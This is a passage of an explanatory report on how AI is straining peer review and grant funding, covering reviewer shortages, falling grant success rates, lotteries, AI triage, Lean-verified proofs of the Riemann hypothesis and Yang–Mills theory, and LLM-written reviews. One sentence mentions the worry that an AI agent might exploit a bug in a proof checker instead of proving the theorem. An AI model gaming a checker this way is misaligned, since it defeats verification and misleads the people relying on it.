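To recruit reviewers, AAAI expected every author to join the reviewer pool unless something serious prevented it, and vetted them by research experience. The committee has 28,000 members, less than two-fifths of the number of authors, and non-authors can also serve on it, so most authors didn't join.

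The wider figures also support the objection. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth in computer science papers on arXiv from 2022 to 2025 into growth in the number of authors and growth in papers per author. The number of authors explains 98.9% of the growth if each paper is divided equally among its authors, and 91.1% if only first authors are credited. AI could still have a large role, because it may be what allows many of the new authors to produce a paper at all. Average output per author stayed flat because the many newcomers with few papers offset a 41% increase among authors who published in both 2021 and 2025.

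But the new authors aren't necessarily able to review the new papers. About two-thirds of the people who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025 had posted their first one since 2021. More than half of the authors active in 2021 posted none in 2025, so many experienced people have left or publish elsewhere. Roughly three-quarters of the newcomers had published before, but some only in other fields, mostly medicine, the life sciences and engineering. An experienced cancer researcher who has started using machine learning may still be a poor reviewer of a paper on learning theory.

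*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues against compulsory reviewing, calling it a "slow-acting poison". AAAI told reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise. Some conferences have since let authors ask for an exemption if they lack the relevant knowledge, but if everyone could opt out freely, there would again be too few reviewers. Even with compulsory reviewing, about a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who could review in return, according to conference figures cited in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

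Most journals have the added difficulty that they can't require their authors to review. In ScholarOne's data, the reviewer pool grew by half, but the number of accepted review invitations hardly changed.

The objection also overlooks resubmission. *Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulated research community in which LLMs play the researchers. When the simulated population grew, the number of reviews per active reviewer after ten years stayed close to the baseline, at 2.07 compared with 2.25. Resubmission increased the load without adding reviewers, and growth and resubmission together produced more submissions than the sum of their separate effects. A community of LLMs is weak evidence about people, but the arithmetic is sound, because new authors can also review, while resubmitted papers only add work. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, authors resubmit the same papers more often when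 submitting is easier.

AAAI's experience shows that a conference can find enough reviewers even when submissions double in a year, if it can require authors to help. It doesn't show that those reviewers can pick out the best papers, and the ICLR scores suggest that peer review has become worse at this.

### Falling back on names

An editor who can't trust the prose, can't find reviewers and can't learn much from the reviews still knows who wrote the paper. Using that knowledge is tempting because it is statistically sensible. Suppose an editor starts with an expectation based on the author's earlier work, then receives $n$ reviews. If an author's papers vary in quality as much as papers in general, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with a weight on the reviews of

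$$\frac{n}{n+r},$$

where $r$ is the same noise ratio as before. With four reviews and the noise at ICLR 2023, the reviews get about 59% of the weight. With 3.09 reviews and the noise at ICLR 2027, they get 42%, and the author's record counts for more than the reviews of the paper itself.

Conferences can prevent this by hiding authors' names, and AAAI removes submissions that reveal them, but editors at most journals see the names. Editors could also use reputation earlier, to decide which papers get scarce reviewers, and an unknown author passed over at that stage would never find out why. In Achim's model, information about quality that arrives before review helps the editor direct reviewers' time, and a good track record provides such information. But a track record describes past work, so it doesn't help editors recognize an unusually good paper by a newcomer.

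Some rules already depend on track records. ICLR 2027 limits each author to one submission with no author qualified to review, which mainly affects people who have never published at a major venue. Since January 2026, arXiv has automatically approved new submitters only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the relevant field; others need a personal endorsement. Li and colleagues point out that these rules aim to protect reviewing capacity and moderation quality, but could exclude capable people and shrink the future supply of reviewers. They recommend counting experience from outside the platform and training real newcomers.

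Favouring established authors could also increase the submissions it is meant to limit. A paper in a selective journal is worth more to its author if it makes editors more likely to read the author's next one. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, either doubling the reward or halving the cost lowers the weakest submitter's chance of acceptance from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10.

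## What happens to research funding when proposals are cheap to write?

Funders receive many more proposals for about the same number of grants. Reviewers therefore spend more hours per grant awarded, and panels choose among proposals that look almost equally good. AI is probably an important cause of the increase, but some of the steepest rises also have other causes.

### More applications, lower odds

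The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) gathered figures on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders in six countries. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose 17% from 2022 to 2024 and 57% from 2022 to 2025, so they grew by about a third from 2024 to 2025. The three-year rise ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which pay researchers with a PhD to work in another country. The 12 funders are RoRI's partners, so they may not be typical.

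Proposals to the Marie Curie scheme rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, a record for any EU research scheme, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The scheme's success rate fell from 16.4% to 9.6%.

Naddaf (2025) reports in *Is academic research becoming too competitive?* that applications to UKRI almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, while the success rate nearly halved. UKRI must therefore have funded roughly as many projects as before. Part of the rise in applications came before ChatGPT.

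Success rates have recently fallen most sharply at the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. The 2023 and 2025 success rates below come from Science|Business, a research policy news service, and the 2026 rate comes from UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition*.

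| Scheme | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, all grants | 36% (2017–18) | 19% (2024–25) |
| Marie Curie fellowships | 16.4% (2024) | 9.6% (2025) |
| ERC Starting Grants | 14.8% (2023) | 12.2% (2025), 8.8% (2026) |
| ERC Consolidator Grants, for mid-career researchers | 14.5% (2023) | 11.2% (2025) |

By the October 2026 deadline, 7,710 people had applied for the ERC's 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than a year earlier. The ERC expects to fund 373 of them, or 4.8%, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). It funded 421 the year before, and its budget for the round has since dropped from €705 million to €594 million. The budget cut explains only a small part of the fall in the success rate. With 421 grants the rate would still have been about 5.5%, and with the previous year's number of applicants it would have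 been 7.8%.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Wilsdon, RoRI's director, points out that the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT's release. But he and Geraint Rees of University College London, who published the figures in Nature, write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether AI caused them (Times Higher Education, *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*, 2026).

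The surge in Marie Curie applications coincided with science funding cuts and an immigration crackdown in the United States, and with an EU campaign to attract researchers from abroad. The European Commission attributes the 2025 jump to an increase in applicants based outside the EU, Science|Business reports in *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*.

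Naddaf's article seems to contradict the Commission, but its figures almost certainly describe where people wanted to go, so they don't show how many Americans applied. It reports that 15,820 of the proposals came from the EU and associated countries and 1,238 from elsewhere, nearly half of those from researchers in the United States. NKS MSC, the German contact point, gives the same number, 1,238, for Global Fellowships applications in its analysis of the results, *Auswertung des Bewerbungsaufrufs HE-MSCA-Postdoctoral Fellowships (PF)-2025*. These fellowships are a smaller part of the scheme and send people already settled in Europe to work elsewhere. *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report* (Strupler, 2026) shows that the United States is the destination in nearly half of those applications.

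ERC Starting Grants used to be open to people two to seven years past their PhD. The 2027 round admitted people up to ten years past it, which added thousands of possible applicants. This change can't explain the rises of 13% and 22% in the two previous rounds.

Researchers also have fewer alternatives. Christina Carlisi, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Naddaf that university budgets are under pressure and that without outside money "you can't really do anything". In some European countries the ERC is the only source of large grants, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. Rejected applicants often apply again, so lower success rates lead to more applications later.

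AI is unlikely to be the only reason applications have risen, since researchers everywhere can use the same tools but the increase has varied between funders. The Research Council of Norway told Naddaf that it had seen no major change, while Germany's largest funder reported 20% more applications for its early-career grants in a year.

One piece of evidence favours AI over the other causes. About 20% of Marie Curie proposals used to score below the scheme's quality threshold, but in 2025 only about 6% did. Wider advertising would normally bring in more weak proposals, though some of the newcomers may have been strong researchers leaving American laboratories. Better writing tools would raise both the number of proposals and their scores.

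Funded proposals also show clear traces of LLMs. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 words and phrases that LLMs overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these terms rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and 27% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The increase shows that applicants use LLMs, but not how many extra proposals AI produced, because people who would have applied anyway leave the same traces.

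### What an extra proposal costs

A journal that receives more good papers can in principle publish more, but a funder with a fixed budget can't award more grants, so an additional proposal can win only if another one loses. Munger adds in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that a paper contains knowledge and a proposal mostly doesn't. If AI improves everyone's papers, readers benefit even when journals choose among them at random, but improving everyone's proposals still leaves the same amount of money going to the same number of projects.

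Suppose a proposal takes $h$ hours to write and $r$ hours to review, and a fraction $s$ of proposals succeed. Each grant awarded then uses

$$\frac{h+r}{s}$$

hours of work. Take $h=100$ and $r=12$. Both are assumed figures, but they match the split of costs that Pollitt and colleagues found at two British research councils, where applicants bore 89%. With the Marie Curie success rates, the hours per grant come to:

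| Case | Applicants | Reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rate, 100 hours to write | 610 | 73 | 683 |
| 2025 rate, 100 hours to write | 1,050 | 126 | 1,176 |
| 2025 rate, 50 hours to write | 525 | 126 | 651 |

If AI halves the time it takes to write a proposal, the total work for applicants and reviewers is slightly lower than in 2024. But applicants get the whole saving, and reviewers do over 70% more work for each grant.

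Applicants may not keep the saving for long. Suppose people go on applying until a grant is only just worth the trouble. If $G$ grants are each worth $V$ hours of work to the person who wins one, and $N$ people apply with equal chances, applications stop rising when

$$\frac{G}{N}\,V=h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Nh=GV .$$

Halving $h$ doubles $N$, which leaves the applicants' total hours $Nh$ unchanged but gives reviewers twice as many proposals to read. In practice the number of applications won't double, because funders restrict who may apply and researchers have a limited number of ideas. But Rees expects the pressure to grow. He says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that AI agents can write and submit an application on their own, so the "marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero".

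Reviewers have coped so far. The Marie Curie evaluation finished on schedule despite 65% more proposals. Before the 60% jump in Starting Grant applications, ERC reviewers told Science|Business that they each had 20 to 25 proposals at the first stage and perhaps eight to read closely at the second, and that this was hard work but manageable.

### When nearly every proposal is good enough

Marie Curie reviewers mark each proposal out of 100, and a proposal needs 70 to be eligible for funding. In 2025, 15,836 of the 16,836 proposals they evaluated reached 70, and there was money for 1,610. That is nearly ten eligible proposals for every fellowship, compared with about five the year before.

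The threshold therefore had almost no effect on which proposals won funding. For fellowships within Europe, the lowest score that won funding was 95.0 in economics, 97.0 in mathematics and physics, and between the two in the other fields. Some proposals that scored 97 got no funding. Scientific excellence counts for half of the total and reviewers mark it out of five, so a tenth of a mark changes a proposal's total by one point.

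Reviewers can't reliably rank proposals of similar quality. If their scores are typically off by two points in either direction, they will almost always rank two proposals correctly when one is really ten points better, but only about 64% of the time when it is one point better. The real error may well be larger. Reviewers of 2,267 British proposals agreed at a level of only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026).

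Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that AI separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance, so that scores bunch together at the top and funding starts to resemble a lottery. Munger calls their data "open-and-shut evidence that the system is broken", which is too strong. The bunching coincided with the spread of LLMs, but the applicants changed in the same year. Choices near the cut-off were probably already uncertain in 2024, when five out of six applicants were rejected. The drop in failing proposals also doesn't prove that reviewers became worse at telling the best proposals apart, because that depends on the spread of scores near the top. Still, it is hard to use scores to award 1,610 fellowships among 15,836 acceptable proposals.

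### Do proposals written with AI win more often?

Funders seldom release the proposals they turn down, so most research on this question has covered only funded ones. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, PNAS, August 2026) uses confidential proposals, both funded and unfunded, from two large American research universities. About 1,600 went to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH from 2021 to 2025. The study also uses the public abstracts of all 131,000 awards the two agencies made in that period.

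For each abstract, they estimated $\alpha$, the share of sentences that an LLM wrote or altered. They used the method that Kusumegi and colleagues had applied to preprints, with grant abstracts from 2021 as the baseline for human writing. The share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. From 2023, abstracts fell into two groups, one with $\alpha$ near zero and another around 10% to 15%, so even in the second group an LLM may have written or altered only about one sentence in eight.

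To measure how unusual a project was, they converted every abstract into a list of numbers, or vector, so that abstracts on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distinctiveness of abstract $i$, with vector $x_i$, is its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of those earlier abstracts. They then ranked each abstract against others from the same agency and year, on a scale from 0 to 100.

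Like the editors of *Organization Science*, Qian and colleagues compared each researcher's work with that same researcher's other work. They also allowed for the year, the field and the amount of money. They report the difference between low use (the 25th percentile of $\alpha$) and high use (the 75th):

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness rank of funded projects | about 5 points lower | about 4 points lower |
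| Chance of winning funding | no clear difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers published from the grant so far | no clear difference | about 5% more |

An extra four percentage points would be useful to an NIH applicant with a one-in-five chance of funding. But when the budget is fixed, one applicant's advantage lowers other applicants' chances, and it would disappear if everyone used LLMs to the same extent. Proposals might still become less distinctive, since they could all move towards what the agency already funds.

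The loss seems to have come from projects that were closer to earlier ones, rather than from LLMs simply making different ideas sound alike. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the abstracts from 2021, their scores barely changed. People who used LLMs more hadn't moved away from their own earlier subjects, but their proposals had come to look more like their agency's recent awards.

Researchers might also use LLMs mainly for safe, routine proposals and write the adventurous ones by hand. The comparison can't rule that out, and Qian and colleagues describe their results as associations. The lack of an effect at the NSF is also weak evidence. The comparison leaves out those of the 1,600 NSF proposals that date from before 2023, and only researchers with several proposals help to reveal a difference, so it could easily miss an advantage of four points. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers may reward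 projects that are incremental and sure to produce papers, and that an LLM can help present such projects well, but they call this speculative.

The extra papers at the NIH were not among the most highly cited, and the study could follow them for only a year or two. Writing a proposal faster doesn't speed up the experiments in it, and the 5% gain is far smaller than the gains Kusumegi and colleagues reported for preprints.

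### Limiting who may apply

In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not accept applications "substantially developed by AI", though applicants may use AI for limited parts of the work. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. One difficulty is recognizing AI text by its vocabulary. In Naser's data, the telltale words have recently become rarer in NSF and UKRI abstracts, but this may only mean that newer models use different ones.

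The same NIH notice limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, which stops anyone from using an agent to submit dozens. The cap does little to limit the total number of applications if the growth comes from more people applying, as it seems to at the ERC. Under the 2027 rules an ERC applicant may normally submit only one proposal, according to *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*, and Starting Grant applications still rose 60%.

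The ERC had tried a stronger measure in April 2026. Applicants who got a low grade at the first stage already had to wait one or two years before reapplying, depending on the grade. The ERC decided to add a year to each wait, including for people it had already turned down. Its 91 panels meet in Brussels for a week twice a year and were designed for 50 to 150 proposals each. Some now had more than 250, its president Maria Leptin wrote in a letter from the ERC (2026).

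Within days, more than 1,000 researchers, most of them senior professors or ERC grant holders, signed an open letter of protest, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). They argued that many ERC breakthroughs came from ideas that panels first rejected, and that a long ban would push people towards safe proposals and hurt early-career researchers. They asked the ERC to invite full proposals only from applicants with promising two-page outlines, create more panels in crowded fields, and seek another €500 million a year. They also wanted national funders to support proposals that just miss the cut. Outlines would save reviewers and applicants time, but they are even easier to write than full proposals, so they might attract more applicants.

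Munger, whom the rule would have barred, also objected to the ERC's advice to let proposals mature. His proposal, a study of political influencers submitted a month before the 2024 American election, had become outdated. A ban based on first-stage grades also assumes that those grades are reliable. On 29 April the ERC dropped the longer waits for every scheme except Synergy Grants, which fund small teams. The record number of Starting Grant applications arrived six months later.

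UKRI announced in September 2026 that it wants to work with universities to manage demand for its most crowded competitions. If universities choose which proposals go forward, they will do some of the screening that UKRI's reviewers do now. UKRI will also test letting its own staff reject proposals before review.

### Drawing lots

Bulla and Mikula recommend lotteries. In a partial lottery, which UKRI sometimes uses, the panel draws at random only among the middling proposals. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) lists the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have used one. The British Academy extended its trial in 2025.

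With the 2025 Marie Curie numbers, a panel might choose 800 proposals outright and award the other 810 fellowships by lottery among the next 2,400, giving each a one-in-three chance. Reviewers would no longer have to decide whether a proposal deserves 96.8 or 97.0, but they would still have to read every proposal. The size of the middle group matters because a draw among all 15,836 proposals above the threshold would give one that scored 71 the same chance as one that scored 99.

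Munger objects that when selection looks like a lottery, people submit as many proposals as they can. The same objection applies to the present system if its choices near the cut-off are mostly luck. A limit of one proposal per person would stop anyone from submitting extras, though it wouldn't stop more people from applying.

### Applicants as reviewers

UKRI plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. The number of reviewers therefore rises with the number of submissions, as at AAAI. UKRI describes trials by two of its research councils as promising. In the example above, each applicant would do 12 hours of reviewing on top of 50 hours of writing. The proposals would need no outside reviewers, and anyone thinking of submitting a half-formed idea would have to consider whether it was worth 12 hours of reviewing.

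Applicants are also competitors, so they have a reason to mark each other down. Funders can reduce the temptation by assigning applicants proposals that don't compete with their own. Some applicants will be poor judges of work outside their specialty, and some will ask an LLM to write their reviews, which would remove much of the deterrent.

### Software that rejects

CRANE, a UKRI-supported cybersecurity research network, used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding round before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After an outcry, CRANE agreed in October 2026 to review all the rejected proposals again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports. UKRI itself is moving more cautiously and will run AI on past applications to compare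 the results with the panels' decisions.

Funders disagree about how much to use AI in reviewing proposals. The Spanish foundation La Caixa appears to be the first funder to do so, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). The European Research Council forbids its reviewers to use AI to summarise or assess proposals, partly because uploading one to an outside system would disclose confidential ideas.

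### Judging the person instead of the text

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on the research team and its past work. Funders could use AI to build a profile of each applicant's publications, collaborations, methods and career, then shortlist people whose record supports what they promise. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* proposes paying people according to whether they delivered on earlier projects, which would reward researchers who finish and publish their work.

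A track record is harder to fake than a proposal, although publication counts are becoming easier to inflate. But relying on track records puts newcomers at a disadvantage, as happens when journal editors rely on authors' reputations. Applications have soared for Marie Curie fellowships and ERC Starting Grants, which are both for people early in their careers, so this remedy is least suited to the schemes that most need one. Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn that it could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded and disadvantage less prestigious universities and emerging fields. UKRI's plan to interview applicants for higher-risk awards doesn't depend on a long record, but interviews take up panel time, which is already scarce.

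Records and polished plans both favour subjects that are already well studied. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, but has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner. The other proposes a similar study of a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always choose that way, nobody will collect the data for the smaller language. An LLM can help the first researcher write a better proposal, but someone still has to pay for the year of groundwork that would make it competitive. Trattner and LaRosa want funders and universities to support work on such questions before it is ready to compete for grants.

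## Can AI take over part of the checking?

A computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid. It can also check whether a program runs or a cited paper exists, though less conclusively. AI can offer only an opinion on whether an argument is sound, and its opinion on whether a result matters is worth even less. So AI can take over a fair amount of checking, but it does best at the parts that reviewers in most fields spend little time on. Better tools could make a big difference, since even in Achim's pessimistic model of peer review, the outlook becomes hopeful once editors can see quality directly.

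### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or an LLM found the proof.

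Mathematicians had formalised famous theorems this way before, including the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. AI has made such proofs much more common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers without any Lean code.

Having Lean code is not the same as having a verified theorem, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, sets out four questions to ask first. In plain words they are:

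1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Do proof checkers accept the proof?

People have to answer the first question, and it is easy to get wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The blog gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The code still compiles because it only states the claim, without proving it. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed and the mistake could go unnoticed.

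The statement can also be very long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

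Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that Xena counts as having Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who skims the list and sees "Lean" beside a title could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

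### The Riemann hypothesis

For complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum $\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\dots$, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other $s$ except 1. It is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros lie on one line:

$$\zeta(s)=0\ \text{ and }\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

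The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out, so the conjecture became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts check by hand.)

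They could do this in a day partly because somebody had already answered the first question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's version. Because the statement was written before the proof existed, nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof.

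Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, but checking a proof this way takes a powerful computer, which in practice limits who can do it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at an earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, the author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

For the third question, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the official statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. For the fourth, they ran several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

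They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Still, he wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. He had just finished it when Alpöge's proof came out.

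Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check using Anthropic's coding agent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the main theorems depend. The proof was also found with Anthropic's AI, but the agent only ran the checks, and the kernels determined whether the proof passed. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

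On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter. It proves the same five theorems, which cover Riemann's original hypothesis and a more general one. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

### Certain but hard to follow

Certification did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of AI tools from three companies, and by 22 November the draft was 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from some estimates, which it proves, and one central inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright and relies on the Lean code for what is missing.

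Some uses of a proof don't require anyone to follow it. Number theorists have published many theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", and those no longer need the assumption. But people who want to adapt the proof's method to another problem need something like Tao's rebuilding of the Jacobian counterexample, with parts they can change, and that is hard to extract from 76,000 lines of Lean.

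AI has clearly helped with this work too, but a kernel can't check an explanation. The people reading the proof have to judge whether the 265 pages make it clearer.

### Was it the right theorem?

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. They had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a computer-checked proof to a committee of five mathematicians and physicists, chaired by David Gross.

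This time no library contained a vetted statement. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They had finished by 25 November and wrote that the hard question had been "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

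No proof checker could have caught that weakness, since the original theorem was true and its proof valid. Finding it took weeks and required experts who knew what physicists mean by the theory. The Riemann proof needed much less of this work because others had already done it. Areas of mathematics with few agreed formal definitions will probably need more of it, as Yang–Mills did, at least until somebody writes the definitions.

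Douglas and colleagues also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel can't detect this, because a proof can be valid without references. Credit matters a great deal to the people who did the earlier work, and it also helps readers, since the older papers are often a good place to start when trying to understand a new construction.

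The committee drew criticism for holding back OpenAI's material while checking it. On 25 November it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed, and said it would recruit more experts but could not promise to review every proof that other people sent in. So even computer-checked proofs may have to wait for a few specialists to review them.

### Code, statistics and references

Most papers have no theorem to formalise, but a computer can still check parts of them. If the authors share their code and data, software can rerun the code and compare the numbers with the published ones. This exposes missing files and altered results, but it doesn't show that the code does what the authors say. The fusion simulation in the GPT-5 collection would presumably give the same map every time, even though the printed code doesn't match its description. An LLM that compared the two might notice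 the mismatch, but somebody would have to check its judgement.

Software can recompute some statistics from the paper alone. For the fish-oil trial, a computer can show in a fraction of a second that the published p-value is probably too low. But the main fault in the template papers on American health data was unreported tests, which no program can recompute.

Even for references, which look like the easiest case, the most sensitive tool that Badalova and Mayr tried flagged about half of the good ones as well as nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose a paper has 50 references and one of them is invented. At those rates, the tool would flag about 25 good references along with the invented one, so an editor would have to look up about 26 instead of 50. That halves the work, but a flag alone isn't grounds for rejecting a paper. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim that cites it still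 requires a person or a tool to read both.

### Reviews written with AI

Editors still depend on reviewers to judge a paper's soundness and importance, and many reviewers now use LLMs. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues scored 10,389 reviews by 2,519 people with the AI-text detector they had used on submissions. By early 2026, over 30% of reviews involved some AI. The fastest-growing group scored between 30% and 70%, which the editors take to mean substantial use of AI in the writing.

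To see whether AI changes what reviewers write about, researchers compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text emphasized theory more and data less. The estimated difference between a wholly human review and a wholly AI one was 0.25 standard deviations for theory and 0.28 for data. The differences for clarity, contribution and statistical methods were too uncertain to draw conclusions from. AI reviews were about as long as the others but much harder to read.

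The editors also plotted each review by its mix of topics. Reviews scoring over 70% for AI covered a narrower range than reviews with no AI text, even when the two groups were the same size.

The measure is crude because it counts words from fixed lists. The list for theory includes "framework" and "mechanism", words LLMs tend to use, so part of the shift may only be a change in vocabulary. The drop in words about data is harder to dismiss. It is also more worrying, because problems with a sample or dataset often ruin a study.

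AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on the journal's decisions. A paper whose reviews were written entirely by AI was about three percentage points more likely to be rejected than one with human reviews, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the effect could be sizeable in either direction. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors very likely ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers.

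Reviewers for AI conferences have used LLMs more heavily. Pangram, the company that makes the detector, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by LLMs, and that more than half showed some sign of AI. Pangram has an interest in finding AI text, but Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which its detector wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000, so false positives are unlikely to explain the 21% figure. However, a detector can't show whether the reviewer read the paper. It may give the same score to a review by someone who studied the paper for five hours and had an LLM write up a page of notes as to one by someone who uploaded the file and copied the answer.

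Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, looked at 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, going back to 2016. They used software to label each sentence by topic, such as originality or clarity. Since LLMs appeared, reviews have become longer and more fluent, with more summary and more comments on surface clarity. Reviewers now pay less attention to originality and to whether others could replicate the work. Changes to the conferences' review forms could explain some of this, but the pattern was stronger when Wu and colleagues compared LLM-assisted reviews with the rest.

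The changes were largest among reviewers with low confidence in their own judgement. At ICLR, reviews from people who gave themselves the lowest confidence score have been getting longer. A long, fluent review used to be a reasonable sign that the reviewer knew the subject, but an LLM makes it easy to write a full page about a paper without understanding it.

Wu and colleagues also cite a study of ICLR 2024 by Latona and colleagues, which found that at least 15.8% of reviews were LLM-assisted. Those reviews tended to give higher scores, and papers that received them were more likely to be accepted. Editors at *Organization Science* read the reports and decide, whereas large conferences rely more on the average score, so a generous AI review probably has more influence on the decision at a conference.

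### Trials of AI review

All these studies observe what reviewers chose to do. Conferences have also tried AI on purpose.

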